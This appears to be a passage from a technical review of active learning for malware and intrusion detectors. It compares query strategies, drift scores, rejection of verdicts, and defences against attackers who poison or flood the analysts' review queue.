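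Finding a class did not guarantee that the detector learned it. After 2,000 labels, 111 of them for an attack called "back", the detector still classified 1,884 of the 1,891 unlabelled "back" records as normal traffic. An analyst could have recognised a new kind of poison in the queue while the retrained detector kept accepting it.

Reviewing only anomalies is a poor substitute for uncertainty sampling. *Active Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Ziai, 2019) also used KDD Cup data, testing ten attack types separately and starting each detector with 1,000 labelled records. In one comparison, the mean F1 score rose from 0.94 to 0.99 after 100 labels chosen by entropy, but fell to 0.93 after 100 labels for the most anomalous records. Entropy sampling had trouble with Nmap scanning, which made up only 0.2% of its dataset, or about two records in a typical starting sample. The model had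 not learned that the number of bytes sent was the most informative feature, and its queries did not correct this.

More recent systems combine the two signals in one score. Haque, Kamol and colleagues (2025), in *CITADEL*, rank Android apps by

(1 − M) + D + (1 − C)

where M is the margin, D is the distance to the nearest labelled app in the model's internal representation, and C is the probability of the predicted class, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Haque and colleagues describe these as three complementary criteria. But their detector has two classes, so the margin is 2C − 1 before rescaling, and M and C are identical afterwards. The score really combines two criteria, with uncertainty counted twice. Distance from the training data can also serve as a query strategy by itself, in the form of a drift score.

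### Comparisons on Android and Windows malware

Manca, Minnei and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Active Learning Strategies for Android Malware Detection*, compared six strategies on 137,500 apps, 90% of them benign. They trained detectors on 75,000 labelled apps from 2017 to 2019, then worked through ten quarterly batches of 6,250 apps, ending in June 2022. For each batch, they tested the detector on it, selected some of the apps for labelling and retrained. Unselected apps stayed out of training. One strategy, expected average precision, is a form of expected utility in which the utility is how well the retrained model ranks malware above benign apps.

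The table gives the average F1 score when the strategy selected about 1% or 10% of each batch.

| Strategy | Linear model, 1% | Linear model, 10% | Random forest, 1% | Random forest, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.765 | 0.765 | 0.666 | 0.666 |
| Random | 0.774 | 0.792 | 0.682 | 0.755 |
| Least confidence | 0.781 | 0.842 | 0.711 | 0.818 |
| Margin | 0.781 | 0.842 | 0.708 | 0.814 |
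| Entropy | 0.781 | 0.842 | 0.711 | 0.806 |
| Expected average precision | 0.795 | 0.840 | 0.700 | 0.780 |
| CLUE | 0.800 | 0.837 | 0.719 | 0.818 |
| Every app labelled | 0.842 | 0.842 | 0.826 | 0.826 |

With 625 labels a quarter chosen by uncertainty sampling, the linear model performed as well as one trained on all 6,250, and the random forest came close. Random selection did much worse with the same number of labels. At 60 labels a quarter, CLUE had the highest score for both models.

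The three uncertainty measures give identical results for the linear model, as expected from the arithmetic. They should also agree for the random forest, but at a 2% budget least confidence scored 0.764 and entropy scored 0.725. This gap presumably comes from tied scores and the randomness of training. If so, differences of up to about four points between strategies on the random forest may be noise.

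The labels came from antivirus scans. An app counted as benign if no engine flagged it, and as malicious if at least ten did and its family was clear. The dataset left out ambiguous apps, so the simulated analyst never faced the cases that would be hardest to judge. The experiment included no poisoning, so the result shows only that selective labelling can keep up with ordinary drift.

The follow-up by Minnei and colleagues suggests that the advantage over random choice depends on the data and the budget. They added 1.5 million Windows programs from the EMBER collections, trained on the first month and updated monthly. The table gives F1 scores for a random forest with its false positive rate fixed at 1%.

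| Strategy on Windows programs | 1% budget | 2% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.663 | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| Random | 0.767 | 0.814 | 0.865 |
| Least confidence | 0.690 | 0.714 | 0.896 |
| CoreSet | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.821 |
| CLUE | 0.713 | 0.768 | 0.876 |
| BADGE | 0.783 | 0.819 | 0.903 |
| Every program labelled | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.914 |

At the two smaller budgets, 1% and 2%, random choice clearly beat least confidence, and margin and entropy did no better. Minnei and colleagues suggest that a small batch can be unrepresentative, with too many outliers or too much of the majority class. The starting model may also have mattered, since one month of training is a weaker basis for judging uncertainty than the three years used for the Android detector. CoreSet, which selects extremes, did worse than never retraining. BADGE was the best strategy overall, though its lead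 over random choice was small at 1% and 2%. Review budgets are usually tiny, so the results at these budgets are more relevant to a working detector than those at 10%. Minnei and colleagues did not test poisoning either.

### An analyst reviewing Windows commands

*Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning* (Ongun, Tian and colleagues, 2021) describes LOLAL, a system that detects attackers who misuse tools already installed on a Windows computer. One such tool is certutil, which manages certificates but can also decode a hidden file into a malicious program. LOLAL adopts ALADIN's design, alternately choosing the most uncertain and the most anomalous command in each class for a human analyst to label.

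The researchers first simulated the analyst with 1,987 labelled commands, starting from ten labels and adding five per round. After ten rounds, the combined strategy had a mean F1 score of 0.85, against 0.80 for random choice, 0.78 for anomalies alone and 0.76 for uncertainty alone. After twenty rounds, the combined strategy scored 0.91 and the others scored between 0.87 and 0.89. Each mean covers only five runs, and the scores for uncertainty alone varied widely at ten rounds.

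In a test with a security analyst, researchers trained the classifier on all 1,987 labelled commands and applied it to 10,522 commands that detection rules had already picked out. In each of three rounds, the analyst labelled the 25 most uncertain and 25 most anomalous commands, and the researchers retrained the classifier. Of the selected commands classified as malicious, the analyst confirmed 58% in the first round, 63% in the second and 73% in the third. For uncertain commands, the rate rose from 60% to 82% over the three rounds. For anomalous ones, it fell from 56% to 50%, then rose to 65%.

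The rise is encouraging, but each round used different commands and the analyst did not review a randomly chosen comparison set. The figures also leave out malicious commands that the classifier passed, which are the ones a poisoning attacker would care about. Ongun and colleagues did not test poisoning, but they argue that an attacker would need to control too many of the millions of computers supplying the data. They say an attacker typically needs to control 10–20% of the training set to reduce accuracy generally, or 1% to plant a backdoor. Their argument is weaker for the classifier's small labelled training set of 1,987 commands, 1% of which is about 20.

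## Choosing inputs by how far they have drifted

Uncertainty sampling leaves confident mistakes unreviewed, and a new kind of malware can cause many of them at once. A drift score measures how much an input differs from the training data. Ranking inputs by this score is meant to send analysts the ones that are too different for the model to classify reliably, even when its confidence is high.

### Why a model can be confident about something new

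A classifier's probabilities show how well an input fits each class compared with the others. They must add up to one even when the input belongs to no known class. As Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021) explain in *CADE*, a file from a new malware family may therefore get a high probability for family A just because it resembles family B even less.

A model's confidence also keeps rising beyond the region covered by its training data. Suppose a detector adds up weighted features to get a score *s* and converts it to a malware probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). Its benign training files score around −2, a probability of 12%. A program with an unusual combination of features then scores −8, a probability of 0.03%. The detector therefore classifies this program as benign with far more confidence than it does its benign training files, although none of them scored near −8.

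### Comparing an input with past members of its class

Transcend, which Jordaney and colleagues introduced in 2017, tests how well an input fits the class the detector chose for it. In *Transcending Transcend* (2020), Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues explained why the method works and built a faster version called Transcendent.

Both versions start from a nonconformity measure, a function that gives a higher number the less an input resembles a set of earlier examples. Distance from the average of those examples is a simple choice. If the detector calls an input benign, the method computes this number for the input and for each past benign example, and takes

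p = (benign examples with a number at least as high as the input's) / (all benign examples)

Suppose the detector classifies a new file as benign, and 6 of the 200 past benign files are at least as unusual as the new one. Then p = 6/200 = 0.03, so the new file is more unusual than 97% of the past benign files.

In this method, credibility is the p-value for the predicted class, and confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value among the other classes. The detector classifies all three files below as benign.

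| File | p for benign | p for malicious | Credibility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical benign file | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| File that fits both classes | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| File that fits neither class | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.98 |

The last file has high confidence only because it resembles malware even less than it resembles benign software. Its low credibility reveals the drift. Barbero and colleagues found that credibility alone was usually enough to detect drift.

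Transcendent treats a low p-value as a sign of drift, meaning that new examples no longer come from the same source as the old ones. The p-value is not the probability that the verdict is right. Conformal prediction, the theory behind it, guarantees error rates only when there is no such drift. Barbero and colleagues also tested CP-Reject, which relies on that guarantee. On drifting Android apps, its F1 scores were similar for the verdicts it accepted and those it rejected, so it did not separate good verdicts from bad.

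P-values are also a coarse way to choose files for review. About 5% of ordinary benign files fall below a threshold of 0.05, which in a large stream is more than analysts can read. Ranking by p-value doesn't fully solve this, because every file more unusual than all 200 examples gets the same p-value of zero.

Which files are selected for labelling depends on the nonconformity measure. For their Android detector, Barbero and colleagues used closeness to the decision boundary, so files near the boundary conform least. Within each predicted class, this ranks files in essentially the same order as uncertainty sampling. Malware far on the benign side of the boundary gets high credibility and is not reviewed, as it would not be under uncertainty sampling. A measure based on distance from the class average can flag such a file if its features are unusual for the benign class.

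The original Transcend had to train a separate model for every training example, which Barbero and colleagues estimated would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Their fastest version sets aside part of the training data for comparison and took 11.5 hours. A more thorough version repeats this with ten different parts and takes a majority vote, which took about 36 hours.

### Measuring distance in a learned space

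A file may have thousands of features, and distances computed across all of them measure similarity poorly. Yang and colleagues' system, CADE, therefore first learns a space with fewer dimensions in which the known classes are separated.

It trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each input into a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. For Android malware, CADE compressed about 1,340 features into 7 numbers. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on pairs of examples. If two examples lie a distance d apart in the compressed space, the penalty is

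- d² if they belong to the same class
- max(0, m − d)² if they belong to different classes

The first penalty draws each class together. The second pushes classes apart until they are separated by the margin m, which Yang and colleagues set to 10.

CADE then averages the members of each class to find its centre. Some classes are more spread out than others, so the system adjusts for spread. For class i, let mᵢ be the median distance of its members from the centre, and let MADᵢ be 1.4826 times the median amount by which those distances differ from mᵢ. An input at distance dᵢ from the centre gets the score

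Aᵢ = |dᵢ − mᵢ| / MADᵢ

CADE flags the input as drifting if this score exceeds 3.5 for every class. Suppose family A has a median distance of 1.0 and a MAD of 0.2, while family B is more spread out, with a median of 2.0 and a MAD of 0.8. An input 2.0 from A's centre and 6.0 from B's scores 5 for both families, so CADE flags it. If it were 4.0 from B's centre, it would score 2.5 for B and count as a member of B. CADE ranks the flagged inputs by distance to the nearest centre, so that analysts see the most unusual ones first.

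#### Finding unseen families

To test the ranking, Yang and colleagues took 3,317 Android malware samples from eight families, left each family out of training in turn and checked whether its members rose to the top of the list. The average F1 score for finding the left-out family was 0.96 for CADE, 0.80 for Transcend and 0.72 for an autoencoder trained without the penalty on pairs. These are best-case scores, for an analyst who stops reading the list at the ideal point.

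The researchers also tested CADE on Windows malware from the security company Blue Hexagon. When trained on ten families, it detected samples from 153 of 160 unseen families, and 94% of all samples from unseen families. When trained on fifteen families, it detected 80%. Some new variants of known families had drifted further than samples from unseen families. These variants counted as false alarms, although an analyst might well want to see them.

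#### Choosing training labels

The same ranking can select inputs for retraining. A detector trained on the Drebin collection of Android apps had an F1 score of 0.70 on Marvin, a slightly newer collection. After Yang and colleagues added the stored labels of 100 Marvin apps chosen by CADE, the score rose to 0.91, and 250 labels raised it to 0.94. With apps chosen by Transcend, the score never exceeded 0.76.

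Barbero and colleagues object that this comparison used an arbitrary nonconformity measure and left out Transcend's thresholds. They also criticise the original Transcend experiments for simulating drift by joining the Drebin and Marvin collections, which creates a sudden change that is easier to detect than natural drift. On a standard measure, the training and test malware in those experiments differed more than three times as much as they did in a set of apps gathered from a single source over five years. CADE's retraining test joined the same two collections, so its gains may also be inflated.

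CADE also lists the features that make an input unusual, which could help an analyst label it. It looks for a small set of features that would bring the input close to the nearest class if they were changed to a typical member's values. For one sample of FakeDoc, malware that signs victims up for paid text-message services, CADE selected 42 features, including permissions to read, write and send text messages. Yang and colleagues checked such lists against published malware reports but did not measure whether they helped analysts label more accurately.

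### Six years of monthly updates

Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, used a score of this kind in a full review loop. They first found that, without one, a detector trained on a year of Android apps fell from an F1 score of 0.99 to 0.76 within six months of use on new apps.

Their main dataset covered 2012 to 2018, and about 90% of the apps were benign. They trained the first detector on 30,533 apps from 2012, tuned its settings on the first half of 2013 and tested it from July 2013 onwards. Each month, the system selected a fixed number of apps for labelling, added them to the training set, updated the detector and tested it on the next month's apps. A second dataset covered 2019 to 2021.

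Chen and colleagues simulated the analyst by using later VirusTotal results as labels and taking malware family names from antivirus reports. A real analyst might face a new family that has no name yet.

#### The hierarchical encoder

CADE is trained to treat two malware families as no more alike than malware and a benign app. When most of the data is benign, it tends to place unfamiliar malware among benign apps. In one example, half the samples of a new family called admogo landed inside or near the benign region.

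Chen and colleagues trained an encoder, the part of a network that compresses the input, with three degrees of similarity. For two apps at distance d, the penalty is

- d if they belong to the same malware family
- max(0, d − m) if both are benign, or if they are malware from different families
- max(0, 2m − d) if one is benign and the other malicious

Each malware family forms a tight group in this space, with the families near one another and benign apps further away. The encoder placed the admogo samples among other malware, although it had never trained on that family. A small classifier, trained together with the encoder, uses an app's position to predict whether it is malicious.

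#### The pseudo-loss score

During training, the loss measures how far the model's output is from the correct label. A new app has no label, so Chen and colleagues compute the loss as if the model's prediction were correct and call the result the pseudo-loss. The analyst labels the apps with the highest pseudo-loss.

The classifier's part of this score ranks apps exactly as least confidence does. The encoder's part compares the app with its nearest neighbours in the training set. It averages max(0, d − m) over the neighbours with the predicted label and max(0, 2m − d) over those with the opposite label, then adds the two averages.

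If m = 0.5, an app that the model calls benign scores 0 when all its neighbours are benign and 0.1 away. It scores 0.6 when it has both benign and malicious neighbours, all 0.4 away, and 0.9 when all its neighbours are benign but 1.4 away. The encoder's part of the score is therefore high when an app's neighbours have different labels or when the app is isolated. But malware also scores 0 if the encoder places it close to benign apps and it has no malicious neighbours.

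#### Continuing from the previous model

A month's new labels make up a tiny part of a training set that began with 30,000 apps. Chen and colleagues give them more influence by continuing training from the previous month's model, called a warm start, instead of starting from scratch. The old model already fits the old examples, so the new ones produce the largest errors and change the model most. An update took about ten minutes on one graphics processor.

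The researchers conclude that a warm start is better for neural networks, but their results are mixed. An improved version of CADE, given 400 labels a month on the newer apps, had an F1 score of 0.68 with a warm start and 0.78 without one. A warm start could also be risky after poisoning, because training begins from a model that has already learned the error the attacker introduced.

#### Results at four review budgets

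The table compares the full method with a linear model using uncertainty sampling, which was usually the best of the earlier approaches. Fifty labels a month is about 1% of the apps in the older dataset.

| Test period | Labels a month | Malware missed: uncertainty | Malware missed: pseudo-loss | F1: uncertainty | F1: pseudo-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2018 | 50 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 0.877 | 0.892 |
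| | 100 | 15.4% | 13.7% | 0.884 | 0.904 |
| | 200 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 0.885 | 0.927 |
| | 400 | 12.9% | 7.8% | 0.890 | 0.935 |
| 2020–2021 | 50 | 48.8% | 27.7% | 0.634 | 0.799 |
| | 100 | 43.1% | 27.4% | 0.683 | 0.801 |
| | 200 | 40.3% | 27.7% | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| | 400 | 34.7% | 21.5% | 0.741 | 0.858 |

Chen and colleagues report that their method needed an eighth as many labels as earlier approaches on the older apps, reaching an F1 score of 0.89 with 50 labels a month instead of 400. That ratio exaggerates the difference, since the linear model with 50 labels scored only 1.5 points lower. The new method had a much bigger advantage on the newer apps, but it still missed more than a fifth of the malware there with the largest number of labels. All the false positive rates were below 1%.

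The choice of apps accounted for less than half of the improvement. With 200 labels a month on the older data, the hierarchical encoder with ordinary uncertainty sampling scored 0.915. Replacing uncertainty with pseudo-loss added 1.2 points, while using Transcendent's credibility instead lowered the score to 0.910. CADE's original method did worse than uncertainty sampling at every budget, which suggests that its success at finding new malware families doesn't carry over to a stream of mostly benign apps.

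The choice of apps mattered most when the detector was confidently wrong. In June 2014, both the new detector and the linear model missed every sample of the Mecor ransomware family, which made up 47% of the malware they missed that month. The new method selected some Mecor samples for labelling, and its F1 score rose from 0.83 to 0.94 in July. Uncertainty sampling selected none, and the linear model's score stayed low for the rest of the year. The researchers picked out this one episode, and nobody had poisoned the data, but a detector trained by poisoning to accept an attacker's files would make the same kind of confident mistake.

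### Choosing labels and withholding verdicts

Using a drift score to choose which samples to label for training improves only the next model. The model had already classified the Mecor samples that arrived in June as benign when the analyst labelled them. The labels helped protect users from July onwards, but not anyone who had installed one of those apps on the day it appeared.

The same score can trigger rejection, in which the system withholds its automatic verdict and sets the input aside for manual inspection. This protects the user before anyone has labelled the input, and can also keep the input out of training until then, but it delays harmless inputs too. Where a delay would be harmful, Barbero and colleagues suggest milder responses, such as asking the owner of a suspicious account to solve a CAPTCHA.

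"Transcending Transcend" tested rejection on 259,235 Android apps, training on those from 2014 and testing on the next four years without retraining. It chose a credibility threshold for each class to maximise the F1 score on accepted verdicts while rejecting less than 15% of the training-period apps. Without rejection, the F1 score averaged 0.48 over the four years. The ten-part version of Transcendent averaged 0.95 on the verdicts it accepted, compared with 0.53 for thresholds on the detector's own probabilities.

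The score of 0.95 excludes the rejected apps, which someone still had to inspect. The system rejected about 26 apps a day on average, and the number rose as the detector aged. An operator can use such a rise as a signal to retrain. Barbero and colleagues also tried the opposite setting, rejecting as few apps as possible while keeping the F1 score at 0.8 or more during calibration. This held rejections below 10%, but the system accepted more wrong verdicts as drift increased. An operator could also train a model to decide when to reject, taking the effort of inspection into account.

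In two of the three versions, the rejected verdicts had an F1 score of zero every month. This shows only that the detector caught none of the rejected malware, because F1 does not count correct benign verdicts. Barbero and colleagues take the score to mean that all the rejected verdicts were wrong, but the detector may have judged some benign apps correctly. About 14 malicious apps arrived a day, so many of the 26 rejected apps must have been benign.

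### Natural drift and drift caused by an attacker

Natural drift comes from changes in the software or traffic, such as a new version of a popular app. In adversarial drift, an attacker injects data to make it look as if the stream has changed. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) write in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* that this false change may make a model adapt when it should not, or slow its adaptation to a real change.

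They argue that existing drift detectors cannot tell poisoning from genuine drift. Many of these detectors raise an alarm when the classifier's error rate rises or the statistics of the data shift. After an early warning, they store recent inputs and use them to train a replacement model, which takes over if the change continues. An attacker who sets off the alarm could therefore get the old model replaced by one trained largely on poisoned inputs.

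Alarms that need no labels have the same weakness. Those that Berruz Chungata and colleagues tested include one that learns the region where most files lie and tracks the ratio of files outside it to files inside. A large number of unusual files would change that ratio whether they came from a new compiler or an attacker.

Korycki and Krawczyk propose a drift detector designed to ignore poisoned data. It uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a neural network that learns a compressed description of the current stream and reconstructs inputs from it. A rise in reconstruction error signals drift. They modified the training so that corrupted inputs have less influence on what the network learns, and they report that the detector was robust in tests on fully and sparsely labelled streams. They consider both individual poisoned inputs and false concepts, which are groups of inputs that together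 imitate a real change. False concepts are likely to be harder to filter out, because their inputs resemble one another, as samples of a new malware family do.

Malware authors cause much of the ordinary drift in security data by trying to evade detection. A drift score is computed from a file's features, so it cannot distinguish a file meant only to evade detection from an identical one also meant to influence the next model.

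Poison that has entered the training set can also make later poison look normal. In the earlier p-value example, 6 of 200 benign files were at least as unusual as the new one. If an attacker gets ten more such files into the benign class, p rises from 0.03 to 16/210, or about 0.08, which puts the next such file above a threshold of 0.05. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that CADE assumes its training set contains no mislabelled or poisoned samples.

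An analyst can label an unusual file without knowing why it is unusual. If it is a new release of a harmless app, the benign label helps the detector adapt, and if it is malware, the malicious label is correct whether its author wanted to evade the detector or poison it. The analyst can also use evidence outside the detector's features, such as what the file does when run, who submitted it and whether hundreds of similar files arrived the same day. If this evidence reveals an attack, the analyst can remove the whole group of files from training. The experiments with CADE, Transcendent and pseudo-loss all used stored labels, so they did not test whether analysts can do this.

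Correct labels do not stop clean-label poisoning. Chen and colleagues warn that an attacker could craft apps with a high pseudo-loss so that the system selects them for labelling and trains on them. They call defending active learning against such poisoning an open problem.

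## Choosing inputs when the attacker knows the rule

Uncertainty and drift scores both depend on an input's contents, and attackers write some of the inputs. An attacker who can estimate the scores can therefore influence which files analysts see. They can hide a poisoned file from review by writing it to score low, or fill the review queue with files that score high.

An attacker who fills the review queue can get chosen examples into the training set, because the system trains on whatever analysts label. If those examples are unrepresentative, they can distort the model even if analysts label them correctly. Filling the queue also keeps analysts from reviewing other files. If they can label 500 files a week and the attacker submits 500 harmless files that outrank everything else, they review nothing else that week. If the system labels unreviewed files as benign, the attacker's malware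 then enters the training set as benign.

*Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that query strategies can favour poisoned samples in image data. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) reports that attacks could defeat a malware classifier and its drift detector together, although adding more poisoned samples sometimes made the attack less effective.

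### The problem as first set out

In *Adversarial Active Learning*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2014) described these risks a year before their malware experiment. They argued that security needs active learning more than other fields do, because attackers keep trying to evade and confuse detectors, so new labels are constantly needed. But active learning rests on assumptions that an attacker can violate, and it can amplify weaknesses that other trained models also have. For instance, a poisoned example has far more weight among a few hundred labelled examples than among a million.

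The paper presents these as open problems and proposes a framework for studying them, including a software testbed called SALT. Brad Miller's thesis, *Scalable Platform for Malicious Content Detection Integrating Machine Learning and Manual Review*, describes a full platform for retraining with human review. The platform's code and 3% of the malware data are public.

The 2014 paper also demonstrated an attack on a two-feature classifier that used uncertainty sampling. In *Adversarial Learning*, David Miller, Hu and colleagues object that the attacker knew the query strategy, the exact decision boundary after every label and the true distribution of the data. They call the last assumption wholly unrealistic, even for an insider, because anyone with that knowledge could build the best possible classifier. Finding the new boundary after each label would take many probes in a short time, and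 more features would require more probes. They also think the attack relied on the analyst mislabelling some inputs.

### Mixing two query strategies

David Miller's group then tested whether an attack could work when every label was correct, and whether a less predictable query strategy would stop it. They used a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a straight boundary. They started with ten labelled examples, requested one label at a time and retrained the classifier after each.

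The simulated attacker saw the labelled examples, the unlabelled pool and the current boundary. Before each query, it added one input on the boundary, where uncertainty sampling would pick it. It chose the input with the lowest expected utility, meaning the one whose label should improve the classifier least.

The defence was a mixed strategy that chose each query by expected utility with probability *p* and by uncertainty sampling otherwise. The researchers kept some uncertainty sampling because it is good at discovering classes that nobody has labelled yet. They averaged the results over ten runs.

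In the first test, each class was a round cloud of points in two dimensions, and the best boundary was a vertical line halfway between the clouds. With uncertainty sampling alone, the attacker's points tilted the boundary within nine queries in one run, even though they were all labelled correctly. On average, the attack reduced accuracy for about the first 15 queries. By then the boundary was nearly right, and more labels along it could even help refine it.

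The second test used images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, and the classifier had to tell 5 from 6. Another classifier, trained on the whole dataset, took the place of the analyst. The attack delayed learning much more than it had in two dimensions.

| Strategy on the digits | Without an attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling only | Best | Worst, and always selected the attacker's inputs |
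| Mixed, *p* from 0.25 to 0.75 | All similar | Better as *p* rose |
| Expected utility only | Fast early progress, but a worse final boundary | Fast early progress, but a worse final boundary |
| Random | Poor | Good |

At *p* = 0.75, the system used uncertainty sampling for about a quarter of its queries, so the attacker could count on only a quarter of the labels instead of all of them. The error fell quickly and steadily despite the attack. Expected utility alone did worse in the long run because it selected too many examples of one class.

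The two test problems were very small, with about 190 unlabelled examples each, and neither used security data. The attacker knew more than a real one would and could add an input before every query. But the test favoured the defence in one respect, because the attacker picked inputs with the lowest expected utility and a rule that picks the highest was almost certain to avoid them. The researchers did not test an attacker who knew about the mixture and designed inputs for both rules.

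Some of the attacker's images looked like a 5 and a 6 superimposed, which a person might refuse to label. David Miller's group suggests letting analysts answer "unknown" and keeping those inputs out of training. They would do the same with the emails in the SpamBayes attack, because their huge vocabulary looks odd even for spam. This approach could stop some clean-label poisoning, but the group did not test it.

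### Reserving part of the budget for random review

Random selection is a cheaper way than expected utility to make part of the queue unpredictable.

Suppose 100,000 files arrive in a week and analysts can label 500. The attacker sends 400 poisoned files that score too low for ranked review, plus enough high-scoring decoys to fill every ranked place. In a week without an attack, suppose analysts find malware that would otherwise have entered training as benign in one in five ranked reviews and one in 200 random reviews.

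| Random reviews | Places the attacker can fill | Poisoned files reviewed, on average | Chance of reviewing at least one | Malware found in a week without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0 | 0% | 100 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.4 | 33% | 80.5 |
| 250 | 250 | 1.0 | 63% | 51.3 |
| 500 | 0 | 2.0 | 87% | 2.5 |

If analysts review R files chosen at random from N, and P of the N are poisoned, they see R × P / N poisoned files on average. This average does not depend on the files' scores, so the attacker cannot lower it by redesigning the poisoned files. Sending fewer poisoned files lowers it but also weakens the attack. Adding harmless files lowers it too, but to halve it the attacker would have to double N by adding another 100,000 files.

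Reserving 100 reviews means that analysts find about 20 fewer malicious files in a normal week. But the attacker can no longer control the whole review budget, and if an attack continues for four weeks, analysts have an 80% chance of finding at least one poisoned file. Finding one file corrects only one label, so the main benefit comes if the analyst recognises the attack and traces the others. The decoys would also be conspicuous in this example, because analysts would suddenly stop finding malware in the ranked reviews.

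How much a defender loses by choosing inputs for review at random depends on the data. The defender may lose nothing where random choice beats uncertainty sampling, as it did on Windows programs at small labelling budgets.

### Limiting one attacker's share of the queue

A quota limits how many review places one source can take. With a limit of five per account, an attacker needs 80 accounts to fill 400 places. Bursztein similarly advises limiting each user's contribution to Gmail's training data, but he reports no measurement of the effect. Quotas are weak when attackers can easily get many accounts. The web mail accounts that Ramachandran and colleagues flagged as potentially compromised could fill a review queue without any of them exceeding its quota.

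Grouping near-duplicates before review can stop an attacker from filling the queue with copies of one file. The analyst labels one or two members of each group and can see how many similar files arrived together, which may reveal the attack. The attacker can make the files less alike, but this takes more work. Copying the analyst's label to the whole group would be risky, because an attacker could hide malware among harmless files that resemble it. BADGE avoids selecting near-duplicates, but its tests included no attacker.

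*Adversarial Learning* proposes a related defence built into the model. A simple spam filter learns one description of all spam, so any unusual batch distorts it. In a "red herring" attack, a spammer puts distinctive words in some messages, waits for the filter to rely on them, and then leaves them out. A filter that can add a separate description for each unusual group of messages would confine those words to one description and could delete it once the attack stopped. The researchers did not test this either.

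### Several scores and secret criteria

A system can also use several scores to select inputs. In their 2019 survey, David Miller and colleagues suggest choosing among the criteria at random for each query, so that analysts label the attacker's samples less often. CITADEL adds its scores together, so an attacker only has to raise the total. ALADIN gives half of the queue to uncertain traffic and half to anomalous traffic, so samples that score high on only one measure can fill only half of it. The ALADIN experiments did not test resistance to an attacker.

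Keeping the criteria secret makes attacks harder, but the criteria can leak. According to the 2019 survey, it is plausible that an attacker could know everything about a classifier, but less plausible that the attacker would also know every detector deployed with it. Random review needs less secrecy, because an attacker who knows that a fifth of the reviews are random still doesn't know which files they will cover.

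*Defending via strategic ML selection* (2019) supports changing the criteria. It models the contest between attacker and defender as a game and finds that a defender with several learning methods does best by switching among them at random. The analysis is early-stage and concerns learning methods, so applying it to query strategies is an extrapolation.

*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) found that randomising a classifier's answers gave little protection against an attacker who probed it repeatedly. A review queue may be harder to probe, because the sender of a file usually can't tell whether an analyst looked at it. But if the system withholds its verdict on files selected for review, the delay shows the sender which files were selected, and repeated probing could reveal much of the selection rule.

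### Guarantees when labels are corrupted

A theorem can cover every attack that meets its assumptions, not just the attacks tried in an experiment. *Corruption Robust Active Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) proves guarantees against an attacker who corrupts labels.

The starting point is a standard algorithm called RobustCAL, which keeps a set of candidate classifiers and requests a label only when the candidates disagree. As labels arrive, it permanently drops candidates that make too many errors. If an attacker corrupts the early labels, RobustCAL may drop the best candidate. The remaining candidates can then agree on a wrong answer, and if they do, the algorithm never requests the labels that would reveal the mistake. A learner that saw every label would recover as correct labels accumulated, so selective labelling makes early corruption more dangerous.

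The researchers' own algorithm, CALruption, never drops a candidate. It estimates how much worse each one is than the best and uses these estimates to set the probability of requesting a label for each input. Inputs on which only poor candidates disagree become less likely to be labelled, but they are not ruled out. After *n* inputs, the chosen classifier's error rate exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

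ε + 24*C*/*n*

where ε is a target that shrinks as *n* grows and *C* is the total corruption, roughly the number of labels the attacker changes. The algorithm needs extra labels roughly in proportion to *C*.

The constants are too large for the bound to be useful in practice. Corrupting 1% of the labels allows up to 24 percentage points of extra error, and reducing ε to 10 points takes hundreds of millions of inputs. Proofs of this kind often have loose constants, so the more useful result is that the damage is proportional to the corruption and need not be permanent.

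The theorem also assumes that the inputs themselves are clean and that the attacker plans every corruption in advance. These assumptions fit an unreliable labelling service better than an attacker who writes malware and watches how the detector responds. Chen, Du and Jamieson leave adaptive attackers for future work. Their algorithm would also be too slow for many kinds of classifier.

*Improved Algorithms for Efficient Active Learning Halfspaces with Massart and Tsybakov Noise* (2021) gives a guarantee for linear classifiers when labels are wrong at random. If each label is wrong with probability at most η, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)². An error probability of 10% therefore requires about 1.6 times as many labels as perfect labelling, and 40% requires 25 times as many.

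An attacker who can corrupt both inputs and labels is much harder to handle, as *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) explains. *Attribute-Efficient Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2020) gives an active-learning algorithm for this case. The algorithm works if the corrupted share of the data is at most a constant multiple of the target error rate ε. However, it makes strong assumptions about the data and allows only linear classifiers that use few features.

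No algorithm can guarantee an error rate of ε if the corrupted share of examples is above ε/(1 + ε). If an attacker controls 5% of the examples, for instance, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below about 5.3%. That would be a poor guarantee for a malware detector, because in the Microsoft data described earlier, passing every file would have given an error rate of only 1.1%.

### Guarantees when the model can abstain

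Other theorems cover models that can abstain when unsure, much as a detector does when it rejects an input. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) introduced the setting. Clean inputs come at random from a fixed distribution, and an attacker can insert any number of others. For each input, the learner predicts a label or abstains, then sees the correct label. It never finds out which inputs the attacker inserted. The score counts wrong predictions on all inputs, but abstentions only on clean ones.

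Suppose malware is any file that scores above an unknown threshold, and the labels so far place this threshold between 0.5 and 0.6. An attacker can send a file at 0.55, then one in the middle of whatever interval remains, and so on indefinitely. A learner that must always predict could be wrong every time. If the learner is given the clean distribution and allowed to abstain, it can calculate when hardly any clean files fall in the remaining interval. From then on, it can abstain on every file there while rarely abstaining on clean files.

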